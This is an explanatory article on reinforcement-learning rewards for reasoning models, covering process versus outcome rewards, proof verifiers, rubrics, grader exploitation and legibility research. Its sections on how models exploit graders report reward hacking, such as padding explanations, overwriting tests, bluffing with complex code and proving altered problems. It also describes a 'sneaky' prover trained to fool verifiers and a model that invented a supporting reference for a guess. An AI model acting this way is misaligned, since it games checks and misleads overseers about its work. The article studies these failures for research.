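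Harder problems also tend to have answers that are harder to compare. Two correct formulas may look quite different, so the Ring-Zero team eventually replaced its matching program with a language model that compared each answer with the reference. For tasks that have no reference answer, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. It describes scaling pure RL to such tasks as an open problem.

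Checking the final answer doesn't check the reasoning behind it. Close to its length limit, Ring-Zero often stopped working through the problem and guessed, since a guess might be rewarded but an unfinished answer never is. When it was asked to count the triangles in a grid, its output gave an "educated guess" of 20, followed by a claim to have found a reference that supported it. When such a guess happens to be right, GRPO reinforces everything that led up to it.

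The problems must also suit the model's current ability, since it learns nothing from those it always fails or always solves. The Ring-Zero team found that about two thirds of its mathematical problems needed no more than 4,000 tokens, and that training on too many easy problems wasted compute and slowed progress. Developers therefore have to raise the difficulty as the model improves.

Developers can also make successes more common. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* describes a way to do this with a copy of the model that has already been through RL. In one attempt out of 16, the trained copy replaces any token the new model picks if the copy gives it a much lower probability. The new model learns from that attempt only if the final answer is correct, and the replacements stop after 60 steps. This made training faster and raised AIME scores compared with DAPO alone,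 but a developer first has to complete a full RL run to produce the trained copy.

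## Should training reward each step or only the final answer?

Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left after a cook uses 5 from a tray with 4 rows of 6. It writes "4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 5 = 19." Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so this solution gets full marks, and training then makes both errors more likely. A process reward depends on the quality of the steps, so the solution loses marks at the multiplication.

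A process reward can also penalise a wrong last step without penalising the correct steps before it. It is harder to automate, though, because a short program can compare two final answers but can't check most reasoning.

Outcome rewards may also encourage guessing, as happened with Ring-Zero near its length limit. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines how models answer hard science questions, conjectures that RL on final answers teaches them to guess and check instead of deriving a result. The paper did not train a model to test this.

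### The first two experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first broad comparison of feedback on each step with feedback on only the final answer. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often human raters found at least one wrong step behind a right answer.

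For outcome-based training, they used the STaR method, which keeps the model's own solutions if the final answer is right. For process-based training, the model imitated human-written solutions, which supervises every step. They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model learned from whether each solution's final answer was right, and the process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one:

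| Training | Selection | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| RL on final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| RL on the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then RL on final answers | majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
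| Imitation, then RL on final answers | outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then RL on the process reward model | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show nearly equal final-answer accuracy but far more faulty reasoning after outcome-based training. In one faulty solution, the model multiplied the right numbers to find how many face masks a man uses in two days and got the right answer, 12, but it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When both had to mark an error for it to count, the rates were 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for RL. When one rater was enough, they were 18.0% and 31.7%.

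The outcome reward model judged steps fairly well, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

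The paper concludes that sound steps require process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it. The results also suggest that the human solutions mattered at least as much as the choice of reward. When a reward model selected the answer, every model that had imitated human solutions before RL had a wrong step in only 3.4% to 3.8% of its right answers, even if the RL reward depended only on the final answer. When a majority vote selected the answer, imitation followed by RL with a final-answer reward left a wrong step in 12.1% of right answers, so the selection method also mattered. The last two rows compare RL on the two reward models directly and show practically no difference.

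In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected a much larger set of labels, about 800,000 on the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each label was likely to correct a mistake by the reward model.

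The trained process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

The researchers used this score to choose one of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. With 100 solutions to choose from per question, the process reward model chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward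 model instead of people to label them. Step labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data tested.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them. A reward model's errors matter far more in training. Suppose one solution in 10,000 wrongly gets a top score. Picking the best of 100 solutions would then run into such an error on about 1% of problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If it had trained on this reward model, more than 500 of those attempts would have wrongly received a top score, and each one would have made the next more likely.

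### Automatic step labels

Human labels are expensive, and harder problems need more expert labellers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step of a solution automatically. A model writes eight continuations from the step, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that do, and its hard label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise.

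Suppose that seven of eight continuations from "4 × 6 = 24" reach the correct answer, 19. Only one of eight continuations from "4 × 6 = 26" reaches 19, through a second mistake, and the other seven end in 21. The soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125, which separates the good step from the bad one. Both steps get a hard label of 1, because at least one continuation from each reaches 19.

The researchers used hard labels, which were simpler to train on, and produced them for about 440,000 solutions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a reward after every step. Its score rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a learned outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, so rewarding each step added about 2 points on each benchmark. The experiment did not include RL with a direct check of the final answer, which has since become the standard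 method.

Alibaba's Qwen team later tried this labelling method on a larger scale and was disappointed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on three kinds of step label. They tested how well each one found the first wrong step in a solution, and how often the best-scored of eight solutions had the right answer:

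| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Best of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judgments by a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The F1 score here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The model trained on human labels detected errors much better than the one trained on continuations, with less than a third as much data. On the hardest problems, it found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 12.1% for the other model.

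The continuations measure the chance of future success, which can differ from whether the current step is correct because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right one. Zhang and colleagues got better labels by keeping only the solutions for which the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting reward model found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judging model's labels.

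The last column has the opposite order, though the differences are small, and none of the three reward models beat a simple majority vote (66.2%). Choosing a solution counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, so a reward model isn't penalized for approving flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. Choosing well is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge steps.

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another method, PRIME, avoids step labels by deriving a reward for the reasoning process from final-answer labels. It updates the reward model on new attempts during training.

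### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole procedure. DeepSeek still considered such models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

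The discussion contains no measurements, so it is a report of experience, not a controlled comparison. The Qwen results support the point about automatic labels. The word "inevitably" is too strong because *Math-Shepherd* reported gains from RL on step rewards, though its training was short by later standards. DeepSeek returned to rewarding the reasoning ten months later.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final answer for a program to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues described how DeepSeek trained a model to write and grade proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They observed that models trained on final answers often produce invalid proofs and also accept proofs with obvious flaws.

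Their method uses a language model, the verifier, to grade whole proofs, so no one has to define a step. The verifier lists any problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. This score depends on the reasoning, but every token of the proof still receives the same credit, as in ordinary GRPO.

To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was

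1 − |its score − the expert's score|

provided that its report had the right format. This has the same weakness as an outcome reward in arithmetic. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier earns full marks for answering 0 even when the flaw it describes does not exist.

The researchers therefore added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that rise, and the verifier had been trained to get higher marks from it.

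The model that writes proofs had a similar weakness. When it had to produce a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers made the quality of this self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × meta-verifier's mark

Here the proof score comes from the verifier, and the meta-verifier marks the model's assessment of its own proof. With full marks for the assessment, the rewards include these:

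| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the model gets the highest reward by scoring its own work accurately. A correct proof always gets at least 0.76, so the model cannot do better by writing a flawed proof and reporting the flaws. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many problems as possible before finishing.

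As the proofs improve, their remaining flaws become harder to find, so the verifier has to improve too. The training cycle runs as follows:

1. The researchers train the verifier, then use a copy of it as the starting point for the proof-writing model and train that with the reward above.
2. The verifier reads each new proof many times. When a reading reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks the report several times.
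3. If enough of the readings with the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score as its label. If no reading finds a real problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.
4. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills, trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. Still, if every reading misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

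For the hardest competitions, the model also wrote 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. At the 2024 Chinese olympiad, it solved four of six problems and part of another.

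These results show that rewarding written arguments can work at a high level, but not how much each part contributed, since the long search would probably have helped any strong model. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single attempt on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded the results, and the model had been trained to score well on earlier versions of that verifier.

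### Later proof verifiers

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) reused most of this reward in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* but dropped the self-assessment term. They trained a 550-billion-parameter model on 9,597 problems that it could already prove in one to three out of four attempts. Together with two related models and a long search, it scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. Self-assessment is evidently not essential when separate verifiers check every proof, although the team did not test the same system with the term included.

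Official IMO graders marked the proofs, so their marks are a good test of the automatic graders. The system's own verifiers and an independent jury of models both put the score at about 32. The whole difference from the official score came from two problems, where the automatic graders credited proofs that officially earned only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. If different models miss the same flaws, adding more of them as judges will not remove the error.

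Other tests had similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had a model grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of hard olympiad problems. The average grade was 73.8, which was 11.9 points from the human rating, and a different scoring rule reduced the gap to 4.2 points. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) required a verifier's reasons, as well as its verdict, to match those of experts. The best verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs. Two other models passed more than 95% of valid proofs but correctly rejected fewer than a third of the flawed ones. Using such a verifier as a training reward would often reinforce bad proofs.

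Better training data can make a proof verifier more accurate. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20,904 proofs with labels on which three language models agreed unanimously over five judgments. People checked samples from each group of proofs. Training on this data raised a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people. Approving every proof in that set would score 59%.

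The verifier's reward depended only on whether its verdict was correct, and a random verdict is right about half the time, so even reports full of repetition and unfinished sentences earned rewards. In the runs that failed, training often broke down within 5 to 10 steps after such text appeared. Yang and colleagues added another model that cancelled the reward for malformed reports. This model did not check the mathematics, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it could not catch a well-written report of a nonexistent flaw.

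Researchers studying verifiers also need proofs whose flaws are hard to spot. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of expert-graded solutions from the 2025 USA olympiad and a method for generating large numbers of deceptive proofs.

### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean provide the strictest check on reasoning. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives m + n as the number whose double is the sum. Lean then checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). It would reject the step "4 × 6 = 26" regardless of the steps that followed.

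The reward can be 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if not. This is a single score for the whole proof, but an answer reached through two errors that cancel out cannot earn it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used formal proofs to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems in 2025. However, every detail has to be formal, including the statement of the problem.

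Fixing the statement in advance also prevents a model from changing the problem. *QED* (2026) reports that models writing proofs in ordinary language sometimes alter a problem slightly, for instance by adding an assumption or proving only a special case, and then correctly prove the altered version. A formal checker compares the proof with the exact statement, but if someone has translated the problem into Lean wrongly, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

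The software around the checker can also have flaws. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that compiled although one of its steps had no proof. Lean lets authors leave such a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and the grading server scanned the text for that word. It missed the gap because a search command had introduced it indirectly, without the word appearing in the text. Only a list of the axioms used by the finished proof revealed the gap, so a training reward should depend on that list as well as on successful compilation.

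### Rubrics for questions without a checkable answer

Most questions outside mathematics and programming have neither a reference answer nor a formal language. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for planning a library's move might give 3 points for keeping the books in order, 2 for a budget and 1 for a timetable. A plan missing only the budget would score 4/6, or 0.67. The criteria can cover the reasoning as well as the result, so a rubric can act as an outcome reward, a process reward or both. DeepSeek's three-level scale for proofs is a very general rubric.

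*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model works well as a judge when it compares a short answer with a reference, but that this approach generalises poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is partly subjective.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, tried to do without a judge by rewarding the structure of the reasoning. Their program sorts the steps of a chain of thought into groups of similar steps and links two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

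½ × C + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how densely neighbouring groups are linked and L is the average number of links between two groups. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems without showing it any answers. Its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for RL with correct answers.

The structure probably doesn't explain this gain. The same base model reached 71.1% when the reward was agreement with its own majority answer and 71.5% when the reward favoured low uncertainty. Since such different rewards give nearly the same result, training probably brought out something the model could already do. The structural reward is also easy to satisfy in principle. If a chain of thought has three groups of steps and moves between all of them, C and L are both 1 and the reward is the maximum, whatever the steps say. The researchers also report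 large gains on open-ended tasks, where there are no known answers to train on for comparison.

### How models exploit graders

A grader's error is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has the true score for every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score. A list of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model has to give the decision and name the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered.

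The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models against different graders for 150 steps and tracked the true quality of the explanations. It started at 0.731:

| What the grader rewarded | Grader's score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the features that mattered | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| The right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Features sufficient to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
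| Including the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |

With the last two graders, the model learned to pad its explanations. A typical one named eight features when three had determined the decision. Those graders gave high scores even as the explanations got worse. With the outcome-only grader, the model already made the right decision nearly every time, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it learned nothing.

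This is a rare direct comparison of process and outcome rewards in training, and the exact process reward did clearly better. But the test measured the same thing as the process reward, and the task is small and artificial. Rewarding sufficiency did harm in all ten repeat runs, though the size of the harm varied and it was statistically clear in only seven. Using a language model as the judge did no harm here.

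Rubrics can lead to the same padding if they list only what an answer should include. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques was rewarded for covering the points in human critiques, and it learned to write far too many points. The researchers then used a score that also penalised unnecessary points. After longer training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while its final judgments got worse. To remedy this, the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

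Other exploits confuse the judge or tamper with the test. An agent in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the judging model to approve wrong ones until the researchers added a style check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites programming models that overwrote the tests they were supposed to pass. Its own experiments found a subtler problem, in which models met the checker's criteria on reasoning tasks without doing the reasoning the tasks were meant to require.

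Developers can look for some of these weaknesses before training. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each grader pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it scored the worse one higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 50.4% for the outcome-only grader, about the same as chance, and 20.8% for the one that rewarded sufficiency. This error rate, combined with a short trial run and whether the grader tended to score too high, predicted which kind of failure would follow. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) similarly tests which of a judge model's known flaws another model exploits during training, so that developers can screen judges before using them.

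## Does rewarding clear reasoning make it readable and faithful?

A reward for correct steps, such as DeepSeek's grades for proofs, doesn't ensure that a person could follow the reasoning or that the model relied on it to reach the answer. Researchers call reasoning legible if a person or a weaker model can easily follow and check it, sufficient if a reader could work out the answer from it alone, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

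A model can have some of these properties without the others. These answers to the egg problem (4 × 6 − 5 = 19) show the differences:

| Written reasoning | Legible | Sufficient | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find how many eggs the tray holds, then take away the ones used." | yes | no, because it contains no numbers | possibly |
| "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19", from a model that had settled on 19 before it wrote anything | yes | yes | no |
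| "4 rows 每行 6 → 二十四, 减 5 → 19", from a model that needed these notes | not to most readers | yes, for a reader of both languages | yes |

To judge whether reasoning is faithful, researchers have to change it, for example by cutting it short, and see whether the answer changes. Reading it is not enough, because a model that works out the answer as it writes could produce exactly the same words as the model in the second row.

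### Readability when only answers count

A reward for right answers gives a model no reason to keep to one language. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 with a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. On an English question, 90 English words out of 100 earn 0.9. When DeepSeek tested the reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, it kept the language consistent, whereas the mixing got worse as RL continued without it. Mathematics scores held up, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer text they can read. The reward doesn't improve the other two properties, since a chain of thought entirely in English can still skip steps or justify an answer after the fact.

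In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used RL to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded only correct answers and measured the effect on human readers. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

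The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower with the trained model's and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. The time limit probably makes the effect look larger than it would be for a reader with more time, since 45 seconds is short for a solution that works through a problem several times.

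### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the other two properties with one measure for each. The first, causal importance, comes from cutting the reasoning off after every token and making the model answer at once:

causal importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the model already favours its answer before it starts to reason, every pₖ is close to p_T and the score is close to zero.

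Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.10 up to some point in the reasoning and 0.95 from then on. The divergence between the two is about 0.43, using natural logarithms. The score is 0.39 if the jump comes 90% of the way through the reasoning and 0.09 if it comes 20% of the way through. With the earlier jump, the model may have depended entirely on its first few steps and spent the rest of the text checking them, so a low score alone does not prove that the reasoning was useless.

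The second measure is sufficiency. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. "4 × 6 = 24, then subtract 5" would score 1, and the plan without numbers would score 0. The test compares the two answers only with each other, so reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, such as 21, both times would also score 1.

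Yu and colleagues used RL to train small open models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems whose answers a program can check. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-3B, and they repeated the experiments on two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All four models had already been trained to follow instructions, but none had been trained with RL to reason.

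When training rewarded only the answers, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks with higher scores before training also tended to have higher scores afterwards. In geometry, for instance, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations that another model could check. When it had to rotate, mirror and crop a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved but its reasoning shrank to a general plan.

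A control experiment makes the low scores more convincing. The researchers trained the same model to answer directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average than reasoning. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, reasoning scored 18 points higher. So on the first group of tasks, the model didn't need the text it wrote. Many of these puzzles are small enough to solve without written steps, and the result may not carry over to competition mathematics, where models depend much more on written steps.

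Fine-tuning before RL changed the outcome. For eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain the steps as if to a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these explanations, left out the final answers, and then ran the same RL. The approximate scores at the end were:

| Explanations used for fine-tuning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
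|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and reached 50–63% with the larger sets. Even two examples had a visible effect. A little imitation seems to have given RL a useful method to reinforce, as in Gandhi and colleagues' number-puzzle experiments.

Yu and colleagues also added one of the measures, causal importance or sufficiency, to the reward for correct answers during RL. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks the model almost never solved, the added reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, because it gives no information about how to solve the task.

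A model could exploit either reward. It could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the results with a stricter version that deletes any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained, which removes most of this concern. They describe no similar safeguard for causal importance, which a model could raise by delaying the decisive step until the end of the text.

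### Can weaker models use the reasoning?

A person who relies on a small, cheap model to check a large one needs reasoning that the small model can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. The problems came from MATH, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and logic puzzles in American law school admission tests.

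They gave two weak models, with about 1 and 4 billion parameters, the first part of a strong model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts, using only reasoning that had led to a right answer. They call the weak models' average accuracy over all these lengths "transfer utility". If it is high, the weak models can use the reasoning long before it ends.

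These six models show the range, with 1 as the best rank out of 12:

| Model | Its own accuracy (%) | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. That fits GPT-OSS-120B but not Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy and rank first and third, respectively, for transfer utility. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17. Transfer utility correlates much more strongly with reasoning length, at +0.68. Longer reasoning tends to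 spell out steps that only weak models need.

The ranking stayed much the same when Roytburg and colleagues used only the part of each text before the answer first appeared. This suggests that it doesn't just reflect weak models copying answers that the long texts mention early. The ranking also changed little with a different weak model.

They then had weak models judge whether a strong model's solution was correct. On MATH problems that most of the strong models got wrong, the 4-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 0.80 on Kimi's and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge flagged. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, but its solutions were easier to check, with an F1 score of 0.63.

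Higher transfer utility was associated with more accurate judging in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in the logic puzzles. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A weak model can redo a calculation in the text, but clear writing doesn't help it check a chemistry fact it hasn't learned. These are all correlations, and nobody has shown that training a model for transfer utility would make its errors easier to find.

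Common reward models do not reward this property. Roytburg and colleagues scored the same solutions with two general reward models and a process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility. Training on such scores therefore does not reward reasoning that a weaker checker can use.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues tried to directly reward solutions that are easy to check. Their method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Anil and others proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, judges them. The prompt determines which of two roles the prover plays. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones, and both should convince the verifier.

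In the main experiment, training the prover had taken about 1,000 times as much computing as training the verifier. The researchers expanded the GSM8K problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and gave half to each model, so the two never trained on the same question. Each round had two phases:

1. **Verifier training.** The verifier sees right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right ones higher scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
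2. **Prover training.** The prover writes a batch of solutions in one of its roles, and RL rewards it according to the verifier's scores and the known answers. Training stops when the wrong solutions of the deceptive prover convince the verifier as well as the right solutions of the helpful one.

Both models then return to their original parameters for the next round. Only the verifier's training data changes, and it now includes the tricks that fooled the previous verifier.

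To compute the reward, the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. With a solution 0.8 above the average or anywhere below it, the rewards are:

| Role | Answer | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | right | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
| Helpful | wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
| Deceptive | wrong | 0.8 above average | +0.8 |
| Deceptive | right | 0.8 above average | −0.8 |
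| Either | either | at or below average | −1 |

The last row gives the prover an incentive to convince the verifier even before the prover has learned to play its role well. Training went less well with a stricter reward that put the role first.

In OpenAI's example of the deception, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the deceptive prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and the father 75. The second error is harder to spot because the reader has to compare the working with the question.

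Over the rounds, the deceptive prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that passed. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, in separate attacks on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, new deceptive provers found no exploit within 8,000 training steps.

The size gap between prover and verifier can be too large or too small. With a verifier only one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

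The researchers then repeated the 45-second test on solutions from the helpful prover. The contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they were as good at judging these solutions as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is the experiment's most useful result, because the training used no human judgements of clarity. The contractors also became worse at spotting the deceptive prover's errors, but this finding comes from a pilot test whose design the researchers call flawed.

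Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. It scored about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this difference the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that training with the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone would have.

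### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could reason in one text and write its proof for the reader in another. Kim and Lee tried a version of this in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to get the right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A deceptive translator had the task of making wrong answers convincing, and it was given the right answer so that it could avoid it.

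The accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems was:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
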